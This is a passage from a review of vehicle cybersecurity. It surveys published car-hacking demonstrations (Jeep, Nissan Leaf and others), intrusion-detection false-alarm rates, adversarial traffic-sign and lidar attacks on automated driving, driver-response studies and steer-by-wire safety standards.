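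*Building Automotive Security on Internet Standards* (2025) measured what happens at start-up when control units have to prove their identity before offering services to each other. The cryptography took 1.7 ms on average, and the paper puts the total extra delay at no more than a few hundred milliseconds. A driver would hardly notice this in a parked car, but it would matter if the network had to restart on a motorway.

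### False alarms per hour of driving

Intrusion detection adds no data to the messages, so it suits older cars whose buses have no room for codes. Its drawback is false alarms. Published tests usually give the false-alarm rate per message, which makes a poor detector look good. Krishnamoorthy and Nandha cite a simulation by Gladis Kurian and Chen in which a filter that detects repeated messages wrongly rejected 0.166 percent of 100,000 genuine ones. Gladis Kurian and Chen designed the filter for small internet-connected devices rather than cars, but on a car's bus with 1,000 messages a second, that rate would mean about 6,000 false alarms an hour.

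| False alarms per message | False alarms per hour at 1,000 messages a second |
|---|---|
| 0.166 percent | 5,976 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 360 |
| 1 in 1.3 billion | About one a year, at an hour's driving a day |

Researchers would need far more data to show that a detector reaches the last row. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (Hossain and Moriano, 2026) tested five detectors that learn from examples on ROAD, a public set of more than 3.5 hours of recordings from a real car. All five performed well on the original recordings. Small deliberate changes to the messages caused few extra false alarms but made the detectors miss many more attacks.

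The recordings contained 1,501,845 normal messages. Even if a detector had flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2 in a million, or about seven false alarms an hour, by a standard statistical rule that divides 3 by the number of trials. Showing with the same confidence that a detector raises no more than one false alarm a year would take about 1,100 hours of driving without any. That figure assumes false alarms are independent, but one unusual manoeuvre could set off many at once.

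Authentication codes have an advantage here because an undamaged message with the right key and counter always passes. Krishnamoorthy and Nandha reset their system 289 times during a one-hour run, and the receiver still accepted all 7,129,630 genuine messages.

### Conditions missing from the bench

That run did not show the 15-second loss because the researchers reset the sender and receiver together. Both were on one chip and shared a clock, a memory chip and a power supply. In a car, a dip in supply voltage might restart the brake unit alone. Krishnamoorthy and Nandha also calculate that if the sender restarted about 64 times without the receiver accepting a message in between, the receiver would reject every later message. They did not test this, but a loose power connector might cause such restarts.

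Capra's timings leave out heat, electrical interference, and the software that handles the message before and after the calculation. The ROAD recordings come from a car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. The rollers do not reproduce a skid on ice or a wheel hitting a pothole, when unusual but genuine messages might look like an attack.

A few researchers have connected test boards to real cars. In *Cumulative Message Authentication Codes for Resource-Constrained IoT Networks* (2020), two Arduino boards exchanged protected messages through the diagnostic port of a 2016 Toyota Corolla. The messages shared the bus with the car's own traffic, and each authentication code took 0.786 ms to calculate. The car's brakes and steering did not depend on those messages, so the test could not show how the car would behave if one arrived late.

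## Demonstrated attacks on whole vehicles

Since 2010, researchers have shown on real cars that an attacker with access to the in-vehicle network can make the car brake, turn, speed up or lose power. Bench tests of components can't show these effects because they don't involve a whole vehicle. The demonstrations differ mainly in how close the attacker had to be and how much the car's safety checks prevented.

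### The Chevrolet Impala, 2010 and 2011

Teams from the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, carried out the earliest attacks on a complete car. Until then, researchers had only sent false messages to isolated parts in a laboratory. In 2010, the two teams used a car's diagnostic port to control the engine and to apply or release individual brakes regardless of what the driver did with the pedal. They did not name the car, which Fortune (2016) later identified as a 2009 Chevrolet Impala.

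In their follow-up study, *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues write that an attacker on the car's internal network could circumvent all the computer control systems. The attacker could not control the steering because it was one of the last functions that most cars did not yet put under computer control.

Critics answered that anyone who can plug a device into a car could just as well cut its brake lines. The teams accepted the point, and in 2011 they looked for ways to attack a car without touching it. They found weaknesses in the equipment that mechanics connect to customers' cars, the media player, the Bluetooth link for hands-free calls, and the mobile connection. Through these they gained control of the car and could also track it, listen to the people inside and steal it. They assumed that the attacker had another car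 of the same model to study. An attacker who got into a garage's computer could reach any car the garage serviced without going near one.

The University of Washington's computer science department (UW CSE, 2015) noted that General Motors (GM) took five years to issue a fix. According to Business Insider's *It took GM 5 years to fix a vulnerability*, earlier attempts had left some vehicles open to attack. GM told Wired, in a report reproduced by Zeus News, that it sent an update to millions of vehicles over the mobile network between November 2014 and early 2015. It developed the ability to update cars this way only after the researchers' demonstration, so for much of those five years it had no quick way to deliver a fix.

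### The Jeep Cherokee, 2015 and 2016

Charlie Miller, then at Twitter, and Chris Valasek, of the security consultancy IOActive, did the research that led to the 2015 Fiat Chrysler recall. After a year of work on internet-connected cars (Fortune, 2015), they demonstrated the attack from miles away while a Wired reporter drove the Jeep on a highway. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) presents the attack as an answer to the claim that such attacks needed close physical access. In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, Miller (2019) adds that the vehicle only had to be switched on, and that the driver did not have to do anything and would have noticed almost nothing until the car misbehaved.

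According to a summary of the Wired report by CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of security flaws, the pair disabled the Jeep's transmission remotely, and the driver had to stop and restart the car to restore it. At lower speeds they could also stop the engine, brake abruptly or disable the brakes. They could turn the steering wheel only when the Jeep was in reverse.

Fowler (2016) reports in *Jeep hackers back at Black Hat with new and scarier method* that the car's own safety systems blocked remote attempts to jerk the steering wheel or brake hard above 5 mph (8 km/h). This limit made the attack much less dangerous. A parking turn with a radius of 6 metres needs a sideways acceleration of about 0.8 m/s² at 5 mph. At 60 mph (97 km/h), the same turn would need about 120 m/s², but tyres on a dry road can supply only roughly 10 m/s², so the car would skid.

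No such check protected the transmission. This may have been deliberate, because a safety engineer could reasonably treat loss of drive as a safe state. After a random fault, a car without drive can usually coast to the side of the road. But an attacker can choose to disable the drive on a busy highway with no hard shoulder, where losing it is much more dangerous.

In 2016 Miller and Valasek returned to the same model and found a way past the 5 mph limit. They made the Jeep turn sharply, speed up and brake hard at high speed. In one test they turned the steering wheel 90 degrees at 60 mph, according to Fierce Electronics' *Car Hackers Take Control of Jeep's Steering and Braking*, and in another the car ended up in a ditch. Engadget's *Jeep hackers return to take over your steering wheel* (2016) reported that they could also apply the parking brake and interfere with the cruise control.

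Fiat Chrysler replied that Miller and Valasek had shown no new way to get into the Jeep remotely, and that fixes made after the 2015 attack would have prevented a remote version. The two researchers disputed the second point, but their test car did not have the 2015 software patch, so the test could not settle the question. The 2015 work showed that a distant attacker could reach the Jeep's internal network, and the 2016 work showed that an attacker on that network could steer the car at speed. Nobody demonstrated both on a patched Jeep. For a safety engineer, the 2016 result matters even if Fiat Chrysler was right, because the attack bypassed the one check that had kept the 2015 attack from being much worse.

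### Gateways, signed software and authenticated messages

The Jeep already had a gateway chip between its touchscreen unit and the rest of the network, but the chip failed because it accepted replacement software without verifying its source. Miller writes that a Tesla Model S attacked in 2016 by Keen Security Lab, a Chinese research group, had the same flaw. Carmakers can prevent this by signing their software, which means attaching a code that only they can produce and having the control unit reject anything without it. Miller doubts that he and Valasek would have carried on if the Jeep's gateway had made that check. They would probably have shown only that they could take over the touchscreen unit.

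Tesla added signed software to its gateway after the Keen demonstration. In 2019, Miller did not know how many other manufacturers had done the same, or how many had a gateway between the touchscreen and the steering.

*Modern vehicle cybersecurity trends* (2025), by Kaspersky ICS CERT, the Russian company's industrial-security team, reports that most carmakers have learned from the Jeep attack. They have divided the vehicle's network into sections, with a central gateway between critical systems and the touchscreen and telematics units. The report considers older cars with mobile connections but little or no such division the hardest problem. The 2014 Jeep belongs to that group.

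Signed software is less widespread. Kaspersky researcher Alexander Kozlov says in a Kaspersky ICS CERT interview, *Security researchers are the main factor motivating automakers to invest* (2025), that touchscreen and telematics units check signatures but virtually no other control units do. An attacker who gets past the gateway could therefore reprogram a unit behind it. Kozlov's colleague Sergey Anufrienko adds that manufacturers new to the market often lack even the basic protections that established companies have added over the past decade.

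Authenticated messages, the third defence, would have made the 2016 Jeep attack harder. Kozlov observes that most cars still use the CAN bus and that manufacturers have not fully moved even to CAN FD. Because a classic CAN message has little room for an authentication code, message authentication is probably the least common of the three defences.

Manufacturers also need to detect attacks. Miller and Valasek attacked their Jeep hundreds of times, reprogrammed control units tens of times and disabled many functions, but the car never reported a problem to the manufacturer. Kozlov says only a few manufacturers collect data that would reveal an intrusion, and he expects vehicle monitoring centres to become common in three to five years.

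Even a gateway with better software has to let some requests pass from the touchscreen system to driving functions. Tamás Pentz, of the Hungarian firm PCA Cyber Security, told McManus (2026), in *Hackers podem tomar o controle do seu carro com um ataque cibernético?*, that designers can't separate the two completely. A parking assistant, for example, needs both the screen and some control of the car. The last protection is then a limit in the steering unit itself, such as the Jeep's 5 mph rule.

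### The 2020 Nissan Leaf

Pentz's firm, then called PCAutomotive, demonstrated a remote attack on the steering of a 2020 Nissan Leaf at the Black Hat Asia conference in April 2025. The electric car was built five years after the Jeep recall. SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025) describes how the researchers entered through the touchscreen system's Bluetooth connection. They then set up a lasting connection over the mobile network, so an attacker would need to be near the car only once and could then act from anywhere.

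*Hackers Manage To Take Control of Nissan Leaf's Steering Remotely* (Glon, 2025) describes a demonstration in which one researcher sat at a laptop while two colleagues rode in a Nissan Leaf. The researcher at the laptop tracked the car, recorded the conversation inside it and played the recording back through the speakers. The researcher also sounded the horn, folded the mirrors, ran the wipers and jerked the steering wheel, all of which worked while the car was moving. *Hackers Figure Out How To Remote Control Nissan Leaf Over The Internet* (Centro, 2025) notes that the researchers did not gain control of the accelerator or the brakes.

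Neither SecurityWeek nor Glon gives the car's speed or how far the wheel turned, so a safety team could not rate the event's severity or controllability from their reports. If the steering responded only at parking speeds, a limit like the Jeep's was still working, but if it responded on a motorway, the driver would have had to overpower the motor or correct the swerve.

PCAutomotive contacted Nissan in August 2023, and Nissan confirmed the findings in January 2024. The conference presentation came about 20 months after the first contact. Nissan told SecurityWeek that it would not disclose specific countermeasures, for security reasons, so owners cannot tell from that reply whether their cars still have the weakness. Jeep owners, by contrast, received a letter with instructions to install an update.

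### A contractor's systems and an unnamed manufacturer

Kaspersky's *Grand theft telematics*, published in October 2025, describes an audit in which its researchers entered a contractor's systems through a flaw in a public web application, then reached the servers that manage one manufacturer's telematics units. From there they could install altered software on a car's telematics unit, which gave them access to the car's CAN bus, engine and transmission.

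Kaspersky says an attacker could have forced gear changes or turned off the engine in any connected vehicle from that manufacturer while it was being driven, but reports no test on a moving car. It also mentions no check by the engine or transmission unit that would have refused such a command, but without a driving test nobody can know whether one exists. In 2015, researchers discovered the Jeep's safety systems only when they tried to steer and brake at speed.

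The audit appears to conflict with Kozlov's remark, published the next day, that telematics units are among the few units that check signatures. Either this manufacturer's unit lacked the check, or access to the servers was enough to bypass it. In the second case, signed software would protect cars from outsiders but not from someone who controls the manufacturer's update system. Kaspersky recommends that the manufacturer restrict access to the telematics platform and make sure telematics units verify that commands are genuine. It doesn't name the company or report a fix.

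### A car tested before production

PlaxidityX tested a new battery-electric car just before series production, as part of the security work under ISO/SAE 21434. According to WardsAuto, the test took two researchers eight working days. Starting from the car's Wi-Fi, they reached the central gateway, replaced some of its software and gained access to the CAN bus. While the car was moving, they could reach safety-critical functions and completely disrupt its operation. The car worked again only after a full battery reset.

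A modern car with a central gateway thus had much the same weakness as the 2014 Jeep. Omer Ziv, one of the PlaxidityX researchers, wants manufacturers to put more effort into secure boot, the start-up check on a unit's software. WardsAuto doesn't report who the manufacturer was, which functions failed or what the manufacturer changed. The test took place before any customer owned the car, when a repair was still cheap.

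Miller and Valasek's attack took a year, and the points method in ISO/SAE 21434 gives any attack that takes more than six months 19 points for time. PlaxidityX's attack took eight working days, which scores 4. That 15-point difference alone could move a feasibility rating from very low to high. The comparison somewhat favors PlaxidityX, whose researchers could draw on ten years of published work and were testing an unfinished car. Ziv points out that attackers have about 20 years to study a car, partly because its technology can already be five years old when it goes on sale.

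Ziv criticises suppliers for testing each control unit alone to pass regulatory checks, because some weaknesses appear only when the units work together. The other cases are consistent with this. In the Jeep, the attackers went through the touchscreen unit and the gateway to reach the steering, and a test of the steering unit alone would have shown it responding correctly to the messages it received.

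### Infotainment systems, chargers and parked cars

Many published car hacks do not affect the driving functions. Pwn2Own Automotive, an annual contest, pays researchers for previously unknown flaws. In *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*, Childs (2026) reports 30 entries on the first day of the January 2026 contest, with 37 new flaws and $516,500 in prizes. Childs's list of results shows that 11 successful attacks on electric-car chargers earned $342,500 and 13 on infotainment units earned $174,000. All but one of the infotainment attacks were on units that owners buy separately and install themselves. The other was on Tesla's own system, through a USB connection.

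None of those results involved brakes, steering or acceleration. Some of the charger attacks altered the charging signal, which could interrupt charging but not move the car. The flaws could still affect safety if an attacker used an infotainment unit as the first step in a longer attack, as happened with the Leaf and the Jeep. The contest does not test such longer attacks, so a headline about "37 flaws in cars" would be misleading.

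The consumer group Which? (2020) found that an attacker with about five minutes of access to a Volkswagen Polo could tamper with its infotainment unit, which can switch traction control on or off. Traction control prevents wheelspin, and a driver who lost it without warning on a wet road might lose control of the car. The researchers could not reach the braking, steering or engine systems.

Two other reports from 2026 describe flaws outside the driving functions. McManus reports that Eric McDonald, a Honda Civic owner, found that anyone with brief access to the car's interior, such as a parking attendant, could install their own software. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* covers a now-patched flaw that let attackers unlock cars and start their engines.

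A Norwegian investigation of Chinese-built electric buses found that the manufacturer could reach certain systems over the mobile network and shut the buses down. Carscoops' *The Car-Hacking Threat Is Real, Just Not The One Hollywood Sold You* (2026) argues that such a "kill switch" is a more realistic danger than remote driving because it could disable a whole fleet. Carscoops also doubts that an attacker could handle a car the way a real driver can. That is probably right about steering a car along a route, but causing a crash takes far less skill. The 2016 Jeep, for example, went into a ditch after one turn of the wheel.

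### How the cases compare

| Demonstration | Access | Driving functions reached | Moving or stationary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet Impala, 2010 and 2011 | Physical at first, then remote | Brakes and engine, but not steering | Moving |
| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | Remote | Transmission; at low speed also engine, brakes and steering in reverse | Moving |
| Jeep Cherokee, 2016 | No new remote route | Steering, brakes, acceleration | Moving, at high speed |
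| Volkswagen Polo, 2020 | Physical, about five minutes | Traction control setting only | Stationary during access |
| Nissan Leaf, 2025 | Once nearby, then remote | Steering, but not brakes or accelerator | Both |
| Kaspersky audit, 2025 | Remote | Access to engine and transmission | No driving test reported |
| PlaxidityX test | Nearby, by Wi-Fi | Safety-critical functions, not named | Moving |
| Pwn2Own Automotive, day one, 2026 | Mostly physical | None | Not applicable |

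Of the attacks whose reports name the functions controlled, none combined remote entry with control of both steering and brakes at high speed. The Impala attack did not control the steering, the Leaf attack did not control the brakes, and control of the Jeep's steering and brakes was limited to low speed until 2016. Safety checks and mechanical design explain some of these gaps. In other cases, the researchers may have stopped once they had made their point.

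Steer-by-wire would remove one of the remaining protections, the mechanical steering column that drivers had in the Leaf and the Jeep. Anufrienko points out that without this link, a driver who grips the wheel firmly may be unable to prevent an attacker from steering the car.

### What one demonstration can prove

A demonstration proves that a path from the outside to a driving function exists in one model with one version of its software. A single demonstration is therefore strong evidence against the claim that no such path can exist. The 2011 study showed that attackers don't need to plug anything into the car, and the 2015 study showed this for an ordinary car on a public road.

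Checkoway and colleagues expected some attacks to work on other models, since manufacturers build many models on a few shared platforms, but they had only one model to test. Judging by the Jeep attack, access seems to carry over to other models more easily than control does. Miller and Valasek could have gained access to any of the vehicles that Fiat Chrysler recalled, but they demonstrated control of steering and braking on one Jeep Cherokee. Kozlov explains that the later steps are harder to repeat on other cars because an attacker must also understand each car's control units, which differ a great deal between vehicles.

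Demonstrations on one company's cars do not show that they are less secure than another's, as Stefan Savage, who led the San Diego team, told Fortune. Miller, for example, used a Jeep that he owned. A failed attempt does not prove that a car is secure either. Which? could not reach the Polo's brakes, but a team with more time might have.

Demonstrations cannot show how often criminals attempt such attacks. Pentz says most of the weaknesses currently appear only in research. Anufrienko knows of no real case in which somebody remotely disabled a car's brakes or fired its airbag, and thinks doing so would take resources like those of an intelligence service. Kozlov says an exploit for a car's modem can cost about a million dollars on the black market. In *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026), Srijita Basu, a software engineering researcher in Gothenburg,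 says a reported flaw in car software need not be remotely exploitable or lead to the driving controls.

Most of the recent evidence comes from companies that profit from concern about car security. Kaspersky sells a secure gateway for vehicles, and PCA Cyber Security and PlaxidityX sell security tests. This affects what they publish and how they describe it, but it does not make their findings false, and Nissan confirmed the ones about the Leaf. Kaspersky's phrase "all connected vehicles of one automotive manufacturer" is alarming, but outsiders cannot check the claim because Kaspersky does not name the manufacturer. Manufacturers benefit when there is less concern, which is a reason for caution about Fiat Chrysler's reply in 2016 as well.

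Confidentiality also distorts the record. Carmakers hire specialists to attack their cars before sale, and Kaspersky ICS CERT says many of these tests stay secret under non-disclosure agreements. The public does not see the tests in which a car resisted every attack, or those in which it failed and the manufacturer quietly fixed it. Regulators could learn more from these tests than from conference videos, particularly if the reports recorded the vehicle speed at which each attack stopped working and the safety check that stopped it.

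## Experiments on automated driving with false inputs and no driver to take over

The attackers who moved the Jeep and the Leaf first had to get into the car's network. An attacker may not need that access with automated driving. Falsifying what the vehicle senses, or the data it receives from other computers, can make it issue the dangerous command itself, so the defences on its internal network have no intrusion to detect.

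### Attacks on traffic-sign recognition

Sign-recognition systems increasingly use neural networks, programs that learn from many example images. Certain printed patterns can make such a network miss a sign, or report one that is not there, although a person would read the scene correctly. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack on a commercial system. Its altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a production car's sign recognition in real driving conditions.

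Later attack papers tested at most one production car model. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide signs from recognition systems and first tested them on research models. The attacks succeeded 60.5, 84.5 and 98.7 percent of the time, close to or above the original results. The researchers then tried the attacks on the cars, using stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They had no access to the cars' software, so they prepared the patterns on public models and relied on them also working on the cars.

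Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, research model and car, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers. However, one of the attacks that worked every time had a reported success rate below 20 percent, so results from research models can also understate the risk.

The researchers think one major reason is a feature they had not expected, which stores a detected sign and its location until the car has driven past. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attacker who wants to show a false one has to succeed only once. Suppose the car has ten chances to detect the sign and a pattern works half the time. If the chances are independent, the sign stays hidden throughout with a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1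 percent, while a false sign gets through with a probability of 99.9 percent. Real chances are not independent, because a pattern that works at 30 metres probably works at 29, so the true gap is smaller, though it can still be large. When the researchers recalculated earlier results with this memory included, some attacks with reported success rates of 50 to 90 percent succeeded 6.6 percent of the time or less, even for an attacker who knew the model completely.

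The same memory makes a false sign worse, because the car remembers the sign until it has driven past. The tests on the four cars covered only hidden signs, so they don't show how those cars would respond to false ones. A manufacturer could require several detections before the car stores a sign, but that would make hiding a real sign easier. A manufacturer could also remove the memory in an update without knowing that it protects against hidden signs.

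### Lidar, position and messages from other cars

Many automated vehicles also use lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. In *You Can't See Me* (2022), researchers hid real obstacles from a lidar by making it discard their reflections. The sensor sent its pulses at constant intervals, which manufacturers often publish. Newer lidars vary the timing and mark their pulses so that they can recognise their own. According to *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, these newer sensors have different weaknesses from first-generation ones, and one team removed objects from their view without matching the timing. Another team injected thousands of false points and tested whether an attacker in one vehicle could do this to another vehicle on the move.

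A missing obstacle in the lidar data leads to a crash only if the rest of the car does not compensate. *SoK* (2025), a review that follows sensor attacks through to their physical results, sets out the conditions:

| Effect on the lidar data | Conditions | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| A real object disappears | The effect is nearly continuous and lasts until the car is close; the object is moving | Collision |
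| The data arrive late | The interference is strong; the rest depends on the traffic situation | Collision |
| The car misjudges its position | The effect lasts for some time | Drifting |
| The car misjudges its own movement | The effect is strong and lasts for some time | Leaving the road |

The first condition matters because a short gap does little harm. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 12 metres, so if the obstacle reappears 20 metres ahead, the car can probably still stop. The first three chains also require the car to give the lidar more weight than its other sensors when it combines their data. A car that relies on a camera or radar when their readings conflict with the lidar's could break the chain. But if the car brakes whenever any one sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker needs to deceive only one sensor to make the car stop unnecessarily, as with the two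 brake channels earlier.

Cars can also receive radio messages from each other, such as a warning that a vehicle ahead is braking hard. As with brake requests inside a car, a compromised sender with valid keys can send a false message. Ban and Jeon's *Investigating drivers' responses to cyber-attacks while conducting non-driving related tasks* describes a 2024 study by Dong and colleagues that modelled attacks on fully automated connected cars. The attacked cars changed lanes more erratically, which increased congestion and the risk of accidents. Every car in the model followed preset rules, so the study shows how a disturbance might spread but not how easily somebody could start one.

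*Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* describes a simulator experiment in which people received a false warning of emergency braking ahead. A person can compare the warning with the road. An automated car needs a rule for this, such as slowing gently until its own sensors confirm the danger. If it slows at 1 m/s² for one second while it checks, a false warning reduces its speed by 3.6 km/h. The rule is less useful when the danger is beyond a bend, where such warnings are most valuable, because the sensors cannot confirm it in time.

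### Who is responsible for a deceived sensor

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, excludes deliberate acts. When a sticker makes a car miss a stop sign, the failure therefore falls under SOTIF if the sticker advertises a band, and under cybersecurity if someone designed it to defeat the camera.

Neither SOTIF engineers nor security engineers can handle the designed sticker well alone. SOTIF engineers judge dangerous situations partly by how often they occur, and could reasonably call the risk negligible because a pattern made to defeat one camera might never appear in millions of kilometres of ordinary driving. Security engineers expect somebody to make the pattern on purpose, but their list of assets may cover only messages, software and keys, not the car's view of the road. They would also struggle to rate the attack's feasibility from published papers, since the average success rate on research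 models was nearly eight times the rate on the four production cars.

If each team leaves the case to the other, both can complete their own documents without anyone testing the production car. The teams might also never compare their views of the sign memory. A security engineer might welcome it as protection against hidden signs, while a SOTIF engineer might worry that the car would store a stop sign printed on the back of a bus.

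The case seems to belong to both cybersecurity and SOTIF. The security team could supply a list of deliberate deceptions and update it as new ones appear, and the SOTIF team could test the car against them and improve its perception. They would have to judge these tests by how hard each deception is to carry out, because how often it has occurred on the road is a poor predictor of what an attacker will do next.

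### How people respond when the car misbehaves

In a car with driver assistance, the driver is supposed to correct the system's mistakes. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* reports a simulator study with 32 people in a Level 2 car. When the car braked suddenly for no reason, 25 of them could not override it with the accelerator, although half the group had received the kind of information found in a car's manual. In a second test, the assistance reached its limit in a bend, and all 32 drivers entered the oncoming lane. Having to put their hands back on the wheel first lengthened their steering reaction times to between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds.

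The study presented both events as malfunctions, but a driver would feel the same braking if an attacker had fooled the camera. Only 22 percent of drivers overrode the braking, far below the 90 percent that a C2 controllability rating requires. The comparison is rough, because failing to override the braking harms the driver only if another vehicle is following closely.

Wang, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *A simulator study assessing the effectiveness of training and warning systems*, presented the events as cyberattacks. Their 32 participants, aged 18 to 26, were driving manually when the car began to weave between lanes by itself. Four groups of eight received training, an in-car warning, both or neither. Drivers who got a warning slowed from about 64 to 39 km/h on average, and those without one from 62 to 47 km/h.

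Parker and colleagues, in *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?*, analysed video of the same 32 people. Seven of the eight drivers with neither training nor a warning made large steering movements, as did all eight with only the warning, compared with five of eight in each trained group. The warning came about five seconds after the event began, while the weaving lasted two to four seconds, so it probably arrived too late to help with the steering. Drivers with the ten-minute training were much more likely to pull over, but they tended to check their mirrors less, which could be dangerous if they braked in front of a lorry. Everyone experienced the weaving last, after two milder events, so they had reason to expect trouble.

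When an attack affects only the screen, taking over can be a mistake. In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) had people solve a word puzzle while riding in a simulated Level 3 car on a motorway. As the car began to overtake, a message on the screen demanded a ransom for their personal data. The car kept driving normally and did not ask the driver to take over, but nine of the 33 drivers with usable recordings did. One of them crashed about four seconds after the message appeared. In another drive, the turn signals failed to appear on the screens, with no alert, and six of 32 drivers took over. The difference between the two drives was not statistically significant.

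Colorado State University's *Take the wheel or let the car drive autonomously?* describes four staged attacks in another simulator, including an altered stop sign and a bright light shone at the windscreen. Some drivers took over, while others let the car continue and collided with something. The light blinded both the car's sensor and the driver, so the driver was not an independent backup. A driver who sees a strange message or a flickering dashboard cannot reliably tell whether the automation still works. Car makers could help by telling drivers in advance how to respond.

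*Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response* found a large benefit from such instructions in an on-road study, in which 50 people drove a medium-heavy commercial vehicle while researchers attacked its instrument cluster. Drivers who did not know an attack was possible took 30.29 seconds on average to react, those who knew took 16.12 seconds, and those who also had a simple procedure to follow took 7.53 seconds. Everyone in the last group stopped. Ordinary drivers in that group needed 224 metres to stop, compared with 828 metres for ordinary drivers who did not know an attack was possible. But 7.53 seconds is a long time if the attack affects steering, and drivers outside an experiment would have to remember the procedure for years.

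Ban and Jeon tested how doing other tasks affects people's responses to attack warnings in an automated car. Their 45 participants sat in a simulated Level 4 car travelling at 55 mph (89 km/h) while messages about six different attacks appeared on a screen with a beep. Participants with no other task took 3.79 seconds on average to press a pedal. Those who were typing took 4.57 seconds, and those who were typing and playing a spoken word game took 4.62 seconds, in which the car would travel about 114 metres. On questions about the surrounding traffic, the idle group scored 84 out of 100 and the two busy groups scored about 29 and 30. The car's motion never changed, and participants expected the messages and knew which pedal to press, whereas a real attack might come with no beep.

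In a robotaxi, the occupant may have no controls to use. In *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions* (Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, 2026), 50 people sat in the front passenger seat of a simulated robotaxi. On average, they rated how safe they felt at 3.78 out of 5 on a normal ride, 2.64 when the car changed its route without explanation, and 2.29 when a ransom message locked the tablet. These ratings don't show that anyone was in more danger, but frightened passengers might try to leave a moving vehicle, which a safety team would have to consider.

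### Steering that must keep working

These response times are why an automated vehicle has to keep operating after a failure. In the earlier lane-keeping example, the drifting car reached the lane marking in 1.7 seconds. If even an alert person needs longer than that to take over, the car has to steer itself in the meantime, and a car with nobody at the wheel has to steer until it stops.

Steer-by-wire creates the same need in a car with an attentive driver. If the electronics fail, turning the wheel has no effect, so switching off is not a safe state, although it is for anti-lock braking. Slowing from 108 to 10 km/h at 2 m/s² takes about 13.6 seconds and 223 metres, and the steering has to work throughout.

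ISO's *Road vehicles — Steer-by-wire systems — System safety guidelines* (May 2026), or ISO 19725, sets minimum requirements for passenger cars and light commercial vehicles. It requires the car to remain steerable after an electrical fault, including one in the power supply or communications. The vehicle reaches its safe state when it has slowed to 10 km/h or less and warned the driver. Until then, the steering system must isolate the faulty parts and keep working with the remaining ones. Its five safety goals include preventing the car from steering itself and preventing a loss of steering, both rated ASIL D. iTeh Standards' *May 2026* (2026), a seller's summary, adds that the car must slow down automatically after certain faults.

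ISO describes the requirements as necessary but not sufficient, and notes that nobody yet has experience of their widespread use in mass-produced cars. The standard assumes that a driver is holding the wheel and has no requirements for automated steering. It therefore omits driverless vehicles, which depend most on steering that keeps working after a fault. Companies still have to carry out a full hazard analysis under ISO 26262.

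The standard also leaves out attackers. ISO/SAE 21434 is not among its normative references, and none of its clause or annex headings mentions security. The standard's requirement to isolate faulty parts works if the system can tell which part is faulty. If both channels accepted a forged steering command, the system would appear healthy. An attacker might also imitate a fault to make the car slow to 10 km/h on a motorway. A manufacturer would have to deal with both cases in a separate threat analysis.

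### The link to a remote helper

A driverless car that meets something it cannot interpret, such as a police officer waving it around a closed lane, may request help from a person in a control centre. That person either advises the car while it continues to do the driving (remote assistance) or steers and brakes it from a distance (remote driving). Remote driving needs a fast, uninterrupted connection, since a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres during a half-second delay. A car waiting for advice can usually stand still, so a delay matters less unless the car has stopped on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station.

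Both arrangements depend on the mobile network, the operator's servers and the helpers' computers, all outside the vehicle. An attacker who gained control of them might tell a car that a blocked road is clear. Designers can limit the damage by letting advice change the car's route but not override its collision checks, much as the Jeep's steering unit rejected certain commands above 5 mph. But the car often asks for help because it has misinterpreted something, such as mistaking a plastic bag for a rock. The helper then needs some power to overrule it, and an attacker who took the helper's place would have the same power. A reasonable compromise would be to limit the car to a low speed whenever a helper overrules it.

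Losing the link to remote helpers can be a problem even if nobody sends false advice, and outages have already stopped robotaxis in the street. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 needed a minute of help every two hours, about eight helpers would be busy at any moment, so a staff of 20 would be ample. But if an attack or a power cut made every car ask at once, the last would wait 50 minutes.

Passengers may also need the link to call for help. In the simulated robotaxi, the help button was on the same tablet that the ransom message locked. A separate physical button with its own connection would avoid this, but it would be another device to secure. It is safest to assume that the link may fail at any moment, so the car should be able to reach its minimal risk condition without outside help.

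## What records of flaws, thefts, failed updates and outages show

An attack on a Jeep or a Leaf shows what is possible on one model, but not how many other cars have similar weaknesses or how often anyone exploits them. Researchers have tried to estimate how common the weaknesses are by counting reported flaws. Thefts, failed software updates and outages offer some evidence of how often they are exploited, because these events happen to cars in ordinary use.

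### What eight hacking competitions found

The largest count of flaws found in whole cars comes from eight Chinese hacking competitions that Wang and colleagues ran between January 2023 and April 2024. Each lasted about 15 days and covered six models, for a total of 48 models from 19 manufacturers. The teams received a car and its phone app, but no technical documents. They had to repeat each attack on a second car of the same model to which they had no legitimate access. Experts confirmed 592 separate flaws from the competitions and another 57 that researchers reported outside them.

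| Where the flaw was | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud platforms (servers that the car or its app relies on) | 245 | 37.8% |
| Infotainment system | 208 | 32.0% |
| Phone app | 66 | 10.2% |
| Driver assistance, gateway and simpler control units | 46 | 7.1% |
| Networks | 31 | 4.8% |
| Telematics unit | 28 | 4.3% |
| Radio, such as keyless entry | 15 | 2.3% |
| Charging points | 10 | 1.5% |

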